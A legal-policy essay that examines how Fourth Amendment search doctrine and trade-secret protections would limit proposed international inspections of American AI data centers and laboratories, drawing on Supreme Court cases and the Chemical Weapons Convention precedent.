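# Fourth Amendment and Trade-Secret Limits on International Inspection of Private AI Facilities

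## Proposed inspections of AI companies and the American law they would meet

An international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence would need a way for each party to verify that the others are complying. The fullest proposals so far rely on inspectors entering the data centers and laboratories where companies build AI. In the United States, most of these sites are private property. Their owners have constitutional rights against government searches and property rights in much of the information inspectors would want to read. A treaty ranks below the Constitution in American law, so the President and the Senate cannot remove those constitutional rights by ratifying one.

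### What there is to inspect

To train an AI model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips in a data center, and developers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a limit in FLOP. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while operations are fairly easy to define and count.

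An inspector in a data center could count the chips, check their serial numbers against a register, read the job logs (records of which program ran on which chips, and for how long), and measure network traffic between chips. The traffic measurements could help the inspector distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), because training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much more bandwidth between chips.

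Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers with as little computing capacity as about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But a satellite image of a building does not reveal which programs run in it, and power draw and waste heat give only clues. The same chips can serve a chatbot's customers one day and train a new model the next. To find out how the chips are being used, inspectors have to enter the building or install equipment inside.

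A laboratory holds the training code, the training data, the weights and the staff. These matter because a cap on FLOP becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would, after a little over four years, match what takes 10^24 today. A lasting agreement would therefore have to restrict research as well, and the evidence of research is in code, messages and what people know. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at only around 5,000.

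These are also the things a company guards most closely from its competitors. An inspector who checks a training run by reading the code learns what the code contains.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Arms control uses two kinds of inspection. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site to check that the declarations about it are accurate. A state that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that includes versions of both and adds continuous monitoring.

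The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. The first limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the drafters were writing, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer may train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and needs no permission below 10^22.

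To make the limits checkable, each country must bring every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days and give a new international technical body a register of them, updated every 90 days. The threshold is based on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s, working at half their rated speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner below the threshold could therefore train a small model unobserved but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own close to that many.

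The parties accept continuous on-site verification at the declared facilities. This may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network-traffic meters, and reruns of declared computing jobs to confirm that the declarations were true. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the chips must stay off. The American precedents Scher and colleagues cite for such monitoring are the two federal inspectors resident at each commercial nuclear plant and the federal inspectors present whenever a meat plant slaughters animals. Those inspectors work for American agencies, whereas the draft would require inspectors representing both the United States and China to be physically present and approve a supervised run in writing before it begins, and either could refuse.

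Challenge inspections follow their own procedure:

- A party asks for one on the basis of credible information about dangerous AI activities.
- An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve it by consensus.
- The country where the site lies must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile officials of a party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site.
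- Both the inspected and the requesting country must have approved the inspectors.
- No country need accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the number by consensus.

Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States could block any challenge inspection on American soil, but the company that owns the site would have no vote. Once the government agreed to an inspection, the company would have a day before the inspectors arrived, and its employees might face a search at the gate even sooner.

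Beyond the data centers, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and each researcher's home country could oversee the interview. The officials could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

The draft's clauses on secrecy conflict. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the technical body may demand checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a supervised run, including the finished model, and it must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, those last two provisions could give the Chinese government an American company's model. Negotiators would have to settle which clauses prevail.

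### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting people inside AI companies, an approach that would use less machinery and give wider access. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, published the paper on August 5, 2026, in response to people who think a slowdown must wait for monitoring technology that no state could cheat.

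Under what Choussat and Khoja call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies of both countries. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code repositories and records of computer use. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company would mainly have to give inspectors access to its existing systems. Inspectors could also question staff at work and use AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the records for signs of a violation.

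Choussat and Khoja propose such broad inspections because they want to enforce finer rules than a cap on FLOP, which inspectors could largely check by counting chips. Their rules would govern how long AI agents may work without supervision, how much computing a company may spend on having AI do AI research, and which abilities a developer may improve after the initial training. Breaches of such rules would be easier to find in experiment logs and conversations than in power-meter readings. Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan would open AI companies to auditors from a rival nation, but reply that the companies' secrets already leak. They think political will is what is missing, and they do not discuss the Constitution.

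Whole-lab inspection would give a rival's inspectors access to a wide area and let them examine what they find there in depth. Past arms-control practice gives little support for that combination. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* sorts 99 verification mechanisms from arms-control agreements of 1959 to 2015. Challenge inspections are found mostly in multilateral bodies, whose inspectors get access to wider areas, while inspectors whom one party sends to another tend to examine particular items in depth.

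### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

None of the understandings the United States and China reached in 2026 provides for inspection, so far as official summaries and news reports show. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists, among the results of the first two meetings, an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks.

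On July 28, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, but it did not offer to admit inspectors.

The US and Chinese governments have moved more cautiously. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. Within the week, the two presidents had agreed on such a channel and on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"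 dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was still unclear which incidents would call for an alert.

In a speech on November 10, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the talks have come to verification, and it would not give anyone access to a company's facilities. In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that they did agree humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their next meeting is due in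 mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Inspections of American AI companies have been proposed but are not being negotiated. The legal questions are still worth settling early, because a 24-hour deadline would leave no time to litigate them.

### The legal terms and the chemical precedent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution secures people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". Courts apply it to business premises as well as homes. A judge may issue a warrant, an order allowing a search, only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and the warrant must describe "particularly" the place that officers will search and what they may seize. For a criminal search warrant, probable cause means a fair probability, on the facts shown to the judge, that evidence of a crime is in that place. For regulatory inspections,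 judges can also issue administrative warrants, which require no suspicion of a crime.

Arms-control inspections fit these rules awkwardly. Routine inspections begin without any suspicion, while a challenge inspection begins with a foreign government's suspicion, which may rest on intelligence that the government will not show to an American judge. Whole-lab inspection, which gives inspectors standing access to every message and log, is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a warrant particularly describe what will be searched.

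A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training code and unreleased weights can qualify. Confidential business information is the wider class of commercial information that a company gives to a government or an inspector on condition that they do not disclose it.

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as a possible way to gather chips into monitored facilities, with the government paying the owners. The clause is harder to apply to trade secrets than to chips, because disclosure can destroy a secret's value even if the company keeps all its files.

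The United States has faced these problems once before in private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and allows inspection of private chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, and an annex to the treaty governs how it handles confidential information. Congress set the domestic rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the Implementation Act). If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant to proceed.

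Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the CWC and cite the Implementation Act as a precedent for binding private companies. In a change that matters a good deal to an American owner, their inspections would need the consent of the treaty's council, whereas a CWC challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

Uppsala University (2026) names two limits to the comparison with chemistry that bear on the law. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so an AI inspector has to judge what a program is for and not merely whether a substance is present. People who can make that judgment are also expensive. Inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.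 A laboratory's competitors would have good reason to hire an inspector who understood what he read there, and a rule against removing documents would not cover what he remembered.

An AI agreement with inspections would leave Congress and the courts to decide whether inspectors may enter a private facility if its owner objects, and what they may see and take away. They would also have to decide whether the company, the US government or the body that sent the inspector bears the loss if a secret leaks.

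## When an international inspection counts as a search

Whether a company can refuse an inspector depends first on whether the Fourth Amendment applies to what the inspector is doing. The Amendment covers only searches and seizures for which the American government is responsible. It plainly covers forced entry to a data center. It mostly does not cover some other ways of checking, such as photographing the roof or asking the power company for its records, so the government could do a good deal of verification before it needed a judge's approval.

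### Why a treaty cannot waive the Fourth Amendment

The leading case on treaties and constitutional rights is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reid v. Covert* (1957). In their casebook edition of the case, Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount how a military court sentenced Clarice Covert to life in prison for murdering her husband, an Air Force sergeant stationed in the United Kingdom. She was a civilian, but Congress had provided for military trials of anyone who committed a crime on an American base overseas, and an agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try such cases there. Justice Hugo Black concluded that the agreement could not make the trial constitutional, because no agreement with a foreign country can give Congress or any other branch of government a power free from the Constitution's restraints.

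Only three justices joined Black's opinion, so it lacked a majority, but the rule has since become settled. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998), a study of the CWC by two lawyers, cites the standard restatement of American foreign relations law, under which no provision of an international agreement may violate the Constitution's limits on the government.

Hersey and Ventura acknowledge that courts have been reluctant to strike down treaties. Judges tend to presume a treaty valid, or they call the dispute a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the President and Congress. But Hersey and Ventura say that, as of 1998, the Supreme Court had never used the political question doctrine to avoid a ruling where foreign policy conflicted with individual liberties. A judge could also protect a company without striking down an AI treaty, by forbidding entry to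 one building and leaving the agreement in force. The United States would then still be obligated to the other parties to allow the inspection its courts had blocked.

### Whether foreign inspectors are government actors

The Constitution restrains the American government, but the inspectors might work for an international body or for China. A private citizen who breaks into an office and takes what he finds to the police may have committed a crime, but he has not violated the Fourth Amendment unless he acted as the government's instrument or agent. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that rule in 1989 to drug tests of railway workers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on it in his separate opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

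The Supreme Court has never set a clear test for who counts as a government agent, and the federal appeals courts have developed their own. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), an article on the constitutional limits of monitoring AI training through cloud companies, describes these tests. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a search as the government's if the searcher performed a public function, acted under government compulsion or cooperated with the government. An inspector checking treaty compliance, accompanied by federal officers, would probably meet that standard. The First Circuit considers how far the government instigated and controlled the search and whose interests the searcher meant to serve.

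Courts in the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which include Texas, California and Georgia, ask whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or to further his own ends. In those circuits, the government could argue that a treaty body's inspector does not mean to help the United States, because the inspector serves that body and may even hope to catch the United States violating the treaty.

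The argument would not help the government much if the owner refused entry. Federal officers would then have to overcome the refusal and walk through the building with the inspectors. Those officers are government actors under any test, and the inspection would not happen without them. Hersey and Ventura add that a 1997 bill to implement the CWC required federal officials to obtain a search warrant for a challenge inspection. They read this requirement as a concession that such an inspection is a search.

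A harder case would be a sensor that sends its readings straight to a foreign inspectorate, with no American official present. A company could still argue that federal law forced it to accept the sensor. But courts devised the tests for who counts as a government agent for private parties, and a judge would be making new law by extending them to an international organisation.

### Entering business premises

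In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to inspections of business premises. It overturned an owner's conviction for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. The Court held that a businessman has a constitutional right to be free from unreasonable official entry to his private commercial property. The law of administrative inspections separately governs how far the government can inspect without the kind of warrant that a criminal search requires.

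An official's conduct can count as a search in two ways. The older is physically intruding on someone's property to obtain information. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case, the Court added intruding on something that a person tries to keep private, if society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable. An inspector who walks into a data center over the owner's objection would meet both definitions.

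An inspection can be a search no matter how little the inspector looks at. In Chatrie, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its old example of an officer who barely opens a front door and sees only a rug. That is still a search, and so is an inspection that finds nothing wrong. Inspectors who only counted racks of chips and found no violation would have carried out a search, just like inspectors who read the training code. So would officials who opened bags and vehicles at the gate before a challenge inspection, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow.

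### Watching from outside

The law on photographing industrial sites from the air favors the government. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect a chemical plant in Michigan a second time. Instead of applying for a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer to take pictures from a plane with a precision mapping camera. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the plane was in public airspace and the open ground of an industrial complex is less private than the area around a house. But it accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its covered buildings.

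The Court also suggested that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology. Anyone can now buy detailed satellite images, so the caveat probably does not cover ordinary pictures of a building or its cooling plant, though it may still cover classified sensors. The Fourth Amendment does not apply when a foreign state photographs an American site from its own satellite without American help.

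It is less certain whether thermal imaging of a data center would count as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house to see whether the occupant was growing marijuana under heat lamps. The Court called this a search although the device showed no intimate details. A data center's heat also reveals something about the activity inside, but the ruling rested largely on the special protection of the home, as Lu notes, and *Dow Chemical* gives industrial sites less protection. A court could rule either way. For most verification purposes the answer would hardly matter, since waste heat is such weak evidence of how the chips are being used.

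### Records held by other companies

A data center's suppliers hold records about it. The chipmaker knows what it sold, the power company knows how much electricity it delivered, and a cloud provider, which rents out computing in its own data centers, knows who its customers are. If the government seeks these records from a supplier, the customer usually cannot object under the Fourth Amendment. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else takes the risk that the recipient will pass it on.

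The third-party doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a person dialed, because the caller had given them to the telephone company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* points out that a broad reading of the doctrine would leave a potentially vast amount of digital information unprotected, since customers share so much with technology companies by using their products.

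Chip sales fit the third-party doctrine well. The buyer tells the seller what it wants and where to deliver it, and the seller keeps the invoice for its own purposes. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, put a person's Amazon purchase history squarely within the doctrine, and an order for several thousand processors is much less personal. Compiling a register of chips from sellers' records would therefore probably not be a search of the buyers.

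Monthly electricity bills should be treated the same way, because the utility measures consumption to charge for it. Readings taken every few seconds would be a harder case, since they might show when a training run started, paused or failed. The customer could argue that it never meant to disclose that much by using electricity. That argument draws on more recent cases about phones and is untested for industrial electricity users.

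Cloud providers hold names, payment details, internet addresses and logs of how much computing each customer used. Lu thinks most of this information falls outside the Fourth Amendment because the companies collect it for routine business. Her example is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, including those customers' contact details and means of payment. President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions. Such a rule still looks fairly secure constitutionally, as long as providers report only what they already know.

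The doctrine defeats the customer's objection, but it does not settle which objections the supplier can raise on its own behalf when the government demands its business files. It also does not help the government against a company that trains models in its own data center, because the most useful records are then the company's own papers.

### What Carpenter and Chatrie changed

The third-party doctrine had few limits for four decades, until *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records from a robbery suspect's wireless carriers showing which cell towers his phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It declined to apply *Miller* and *Smith* because the records were far more revealing than cheques or dialed numbers, and because people do not really choose to share them, since a phone generates them automatically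 and modern life requires a phone. The Court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

*Chatrie* answered that. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History, a service that logged users' positions about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters. Google first gave the police anonymous data on the 19 users within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

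On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's data, because a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of his phone's location. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to matter and that Location History was an optional service. She wrote that a search does not depend on the government learning a certain amount, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to switch something on.

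*Chatrie* therefore closes the exception that *Carpenter* had seemed to leave for short periods of location data. It also makes it much harder to argue that phone users give up their Fourth Amendment rights by agreeing to use an app. For an AI agreement, the most direct effect would be on monitoring people. An inspectorate might want to know whether some of an AI company's technical staff had begun meeting at an undeclared site. If American officials obtained the staff's phone locations from a technology company to find out, that would be a search, even if the data covered only a single afternoon.

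The effect on computing records is harder to predict. The holding concerns location data, and the majority did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. The majority was concerned with private facts about individuals, such as where they worship, which doctors they see, and whom they spend the night with. A log showing that a company ran 8,000 chips for three weeks contains no such facts. Alito complained that the Court had given no way to tell which business records remain unprotected, and that complaint is fair for cloud computing.

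Two other passages would help a company more. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which a user regards as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers. Training code and model weights on rented machines are much closer to documents than to a bank's record of deposits. Gorsuch, in an opinion no other justice joined, would go further and replace the test of reasonable expectations with the question of whether the data are a person's "papers" or "effects". He found that Chatrie had a strong claim to own his location history because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out. An AI developer has at least as good a claim to its weights.

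Alito argued in the government's favor that Google had handed over only a spreadsheet of facts drawn from Chatrie's files, not the files themselves, and that nobody owns the historical facts about his own movements. The majority did not accept this argument for phones. It is more persuasive when applied to a cloud provider's statement that a customer used 10^24 FLOP in March, because that is a single figure about a service the provider itself supplied.

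The Court left the warrant's validity to the court of appeals. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the warrant's later stages invalid because the officers chose whose data to examine more closely without going back to a judge. The same objection would apply to inspectors who skimmed a laboratory's logs and then decided for themselves which projects to open.

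### The contents of customers' jobs

Usage records show that a customer trained a large model. To learn what kind of model it is, inspectors might need to see the code, the data or the model itself, and the government might order the cloud provider to examine these for the inspectors. Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, argues that this would often be an unconstitutional search.

She starts with the cloud provider, which is a private party when it looks through customers' files for its own reasons but may become the government's agent when a statute orders it to look. She draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. A law ordering cloud providers to monitor training runs, by contrast,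 would require them to look. Amazon, Microsoft and Google show no public sign of examining what their customers' models contain, so they would struggle to claim that they had started doing so for business reasons.

Lu next asks whether customers can reasonably expect privacy. All three providers offer encryption and confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data unreadable to the provider even while the chips process it. She compares using these protections to locking a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption creates no reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Amendment did not historically protect. Lu answers that a translator can learn a language, but nobody can guess an encryption key. Her view of modern encryption seems better, though she acknowledges that no court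 has settled the question for cloud data.

Finally, she applies the distinction in *Smith* between the number dialed and the conversation. She compares the amount of computing a customer bought to the number, and the encrypted contents of the job to the conversation. The distinction works for an invoice but is less clear for detailed logs, because network traffic between chips is technically not content, yet it can reveal whether a customer is training a model.

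*Chatrie*'s comparison with documents strengthens Lu's argument about contents, and the decision leaves her view of usage records largely intact. Courts still disagree on whether a customer consents to searches by accepting a provider's terms of service. They also disagree on whether officials may open a file that a provider's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits treat opening such a file as a new search, but the Fifth and Sixth do not. An automated alarm for suspicious training runs would raise the same question. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to express in code a view of privacy that it rejects.

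She recommends that governments collect only objective measures of computing use, and concedes that the scheme becomes less useful the less information regulators receive. Such measures might be nearly enough to enforce a treaty that limits FLOP, but they would do little to enforce the more detailed rules that Choussat and Khoja propose.

### Devices that monitor continuously

*United States v. Jones* (2012) is the starting point for the cameras and meters that the draft agreement would leave in data centers. In that case, officers attached a GPS device to a suspect's car. Five justices found a search because the government had physically intruded on the vehicle. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads.

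The physical-intrusion test is more useful for a data center because it does not depend on how personal the information is. If officials attach a meter to a company's equipment without permission to learn what the equipment is doing, they have intruded on its property to obtain information, which is a search under this test. Using a meter that reported only one number a day would make the intrusion easier to justify, but it would probably still be a search. A meter on the utility's side of the fence does not touch the company's property, so the third-party doctrine would be a better guide.

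The closest case about compulsory monitoring of a business concerns fishing boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, issued a rule requiring charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that recorded their position at least once an hour, day and night, and made the data available to the government. Owners had to pay about $3,000 for the device and $40 to $75 a month for service, out of a typical net income of roughly $26,000 a year. The rule applied even when an owner took the boat out for pleasure.

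In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set aside a federal rule on charter fishing. The court said the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment" but did not decide that question because it found that the agency had broken rulemaking law. According to the NCLA, the legal group that represented the boat owners, the government had argued that charter fishing is a closely regulated industry, a category in which courts allow some inspections without a warrant.

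The Fifth Circuit's reasons matter for anyone drafting an AI statute. The fisheries law let the agency require equipment that helped enforce it, and the government said that GPS would check the owners' reports. The court accepted that an agency has some interest in verifying self-reports and need not wait for someone to cheat. But the law called for data on catches, fishing gear, and where and how long people fished, while the device showed only where the boat was. The owners already declared their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report.

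Congress could avoid much of that trouble by expressly authorising each type of device and tying it to a declaration that the device can check. A power meter used to check a declared amount of computing would have a clearer purpose than the trackers did. A data center also has no equivalent of the private trips that the trackers recorded on an owner's day off. These points would help show that the monitoring is reasonable, but they would not stop it from being a search. The constitutional question that the Fifth Circuit left open would arise again if a company refused to let the devices be installed.

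| Method | Is it a search? | Main authority | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled entry with US escorts | Yes | *See* (1967) | Whether inspectors acting without US officials are government actors |
| Aerial and satellite photography | Generally no | *Dow Chemical* (1986) | Advanced sensors not available to the public |
| Thermal imaging | Yes for a home | *Kyllo* (2001) | **Unsettled** for a data center |
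| Chip sales records | Probably not, as regards the buyer | *Miller* (1976) | What the seller itself may refuse |
| Electricity records | Probably not for ordinary bills | *Miller*; *Smith* (1979) | Readings detailed enough to reveal the work being done |
| Cloud provider's customer records | Probably not | *Smith*; Lu | Detailed usage logs after *Chatrie* |
| Staff members' phone locations | Yes | *Carpenter* (2018); *Chatrie* (2026) | What a valid warrant must specify |
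| Contents of customers' jobs | Probably, if the government compels access | Lu; *Chatrie* by analogy | **Unsettled**: company data, terms of service, automated flags |
| Monitoring devices installed on site | Probably, if the owner has not agreed | *Jones* (2012) | **Unsettled** for regulated businesses; the Fifth Circuit did not decide |

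## Inspection without probable cause: administrative warrants and closely regulated industries

If an inspection counts as a search, the Fourth Amendment requires it to be reasonable. In a criminal investigation, that usually means a warrant based on probable cause. A routine arms-control inspection could never meet that standard, because it begins without suspicion of anyone. The same is true of routine fire, housing and factory inspections, so since 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed judges to issue administrative warrants for sites that officials have chosen by neutral rules. It has also allowed inspectors to enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. Routine inspections under an AI agreement could probably go ahead on administrative warrants, but it is doubtful that they could go ahead without any warrant. A challenge inspection fits neither arrangement well.

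### Warrants that require no suspicion

At first the Court did not require health inspectors to get a warrant. The law-review article *Administrative Searches* (1975) describes *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), in which a Baltimore inspector wanted to look in a man's basement because the health department had evidence of rats. The Court held, five to four, that the inspector did not need a warrant.

The Court changed course in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). As Hersey and Ventura recount, the manager of a San Francisco apartment building told a housing inspector that a tenant named Camara was living in his ground-floor premises, which the occupancy permit did not allow. Camara refused three times to admit inspectors without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The Court held that he was entitled to insist on a warrant, but it also redefined what a judge must find before issuing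 one. A judge may issue the warrant if the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and the building meets them, even without evidence that this particular building violates the code. Those standards might be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood.

The Court justified the lower standard by weighing the public's need for inspections against the intrusion on the occupant. Cities had long run such programs with public acceptance, and the Court doubted that anything else would find hazards like faulty wiring. It considered the intrusion fairly small because the inspections were not personal and did not aim to find evidence of crime. A warrant of this kind mainly protects owners from arbitrary selection, since a judge confirms that the building was chosen under a rule rather than at the inspector's discretion.

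*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same reasoning to workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act let federal inspectors enter almost any workplace without a warrant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA*, a business owner named Barlow turned an inspector away, disobeyed a court order to admit him and sued to stop the search. The Supreme Court ruled for Barlow. It accepted that employers could quickly hide or fix many hazards, but judges can issue warrants without notifying the employer, so requiring a warrant need not prevent surprise inspections.

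Under *Barlow's*, officials can obtain an administrative warrant either by showing that neutral standards led them to the site or by offering specific evidence of an existing violation. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a Justice Department lawyer relied on this part of the opinion to defend the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections before a Senate subcommittee.

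Neutral standards would suit routine inspections of declared data centers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already calls for a register of chip clusters. Congress could order a fixed number of visits a year to each registered site, with more for larger clusters, and a judge would only have to confirm that the site was on the register and due for a visit. Continuous monitoring would be harder to authorize this way, because *Camara* and *Barlow's* dealt with temporary visits, and a warrant for permanent cameras or a resident inspector would extend those cases considerably.

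### Trades that inspectors may enter without a warrant

The liquor trade was the earliest exception. In *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke into a caterer's locked storeroom and took bottles of liquor. The Court said that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, whom governments had supervised since colonial times. The caterer still won, because Congress had set a fine for refusing entry and had not authorized force. An AI statute that didn't say what happens after a refusal could likewise leave inspectors without authority to force entry.

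*United States v. Biswell* (1972) added gun dealers to the closely regulated industries. The Court reasoned that anyone who accepts a federal license to sell guns knows the business will be subject to inspection. Hersey and Ventura describe this as a theory of implied consent, which later cases replaced with closer attention to how the legislature had designed the inspections.

The change came in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which excused inspectors of mines and quarries from getting a warrant. Rotunda, a constitutional lawyer, complains in the article *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998) that commentators often miss the Court's reasons. The statute covered every mine and fixed how often inspectors must visit, and operators could learn from published safety rules what the inspectors would look for. If an operator refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The Secretary of Labor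 had to sue for an injunction, which gave the operator a hearing. Rotunda points out that a warrant would have protected the operator less, because the government normally applies for one without the owner present.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) supplied the test that courts still use. Police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard whose owner had neither the required license nor the required record of his vehicles, and they found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search. Once a business belongs to a closely regulated industry, officials may inspect it without a warrant on three conditions:

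- The government has a substantial interest in the regulations that the inspection enforces.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make those regulations work.
- The statute provides an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will occur and by limiting their time, place and scope.

New York met the last condition by allowing inspections only during business hours and only of records, vehicles and parts. The Court accepted that police officers carried out the inspections. It also accepted that the statute targeted car theft, which was already a crime, because a state may address the same problem with both regulations and criminal penalties.

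### How *Patel* narrowed the exception

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, an ordinance that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show their guest records to any police officer who asked. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that, outside the exceptions, an owner must have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker before being penalized for refusing. The requirement is fairly light, since an administrative subpoena that the owner can contest is enough, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains. If an officer reasonably suspects that the owner will tamper with the records, the officer can seize them until the dispute is over.

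The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Nothing inherent in running a hotel, she wrote, poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, thought hotels did qualify. Google, which now trains some of the leading AI models, had filed a brief arguing that the exception did not apply to hotels.

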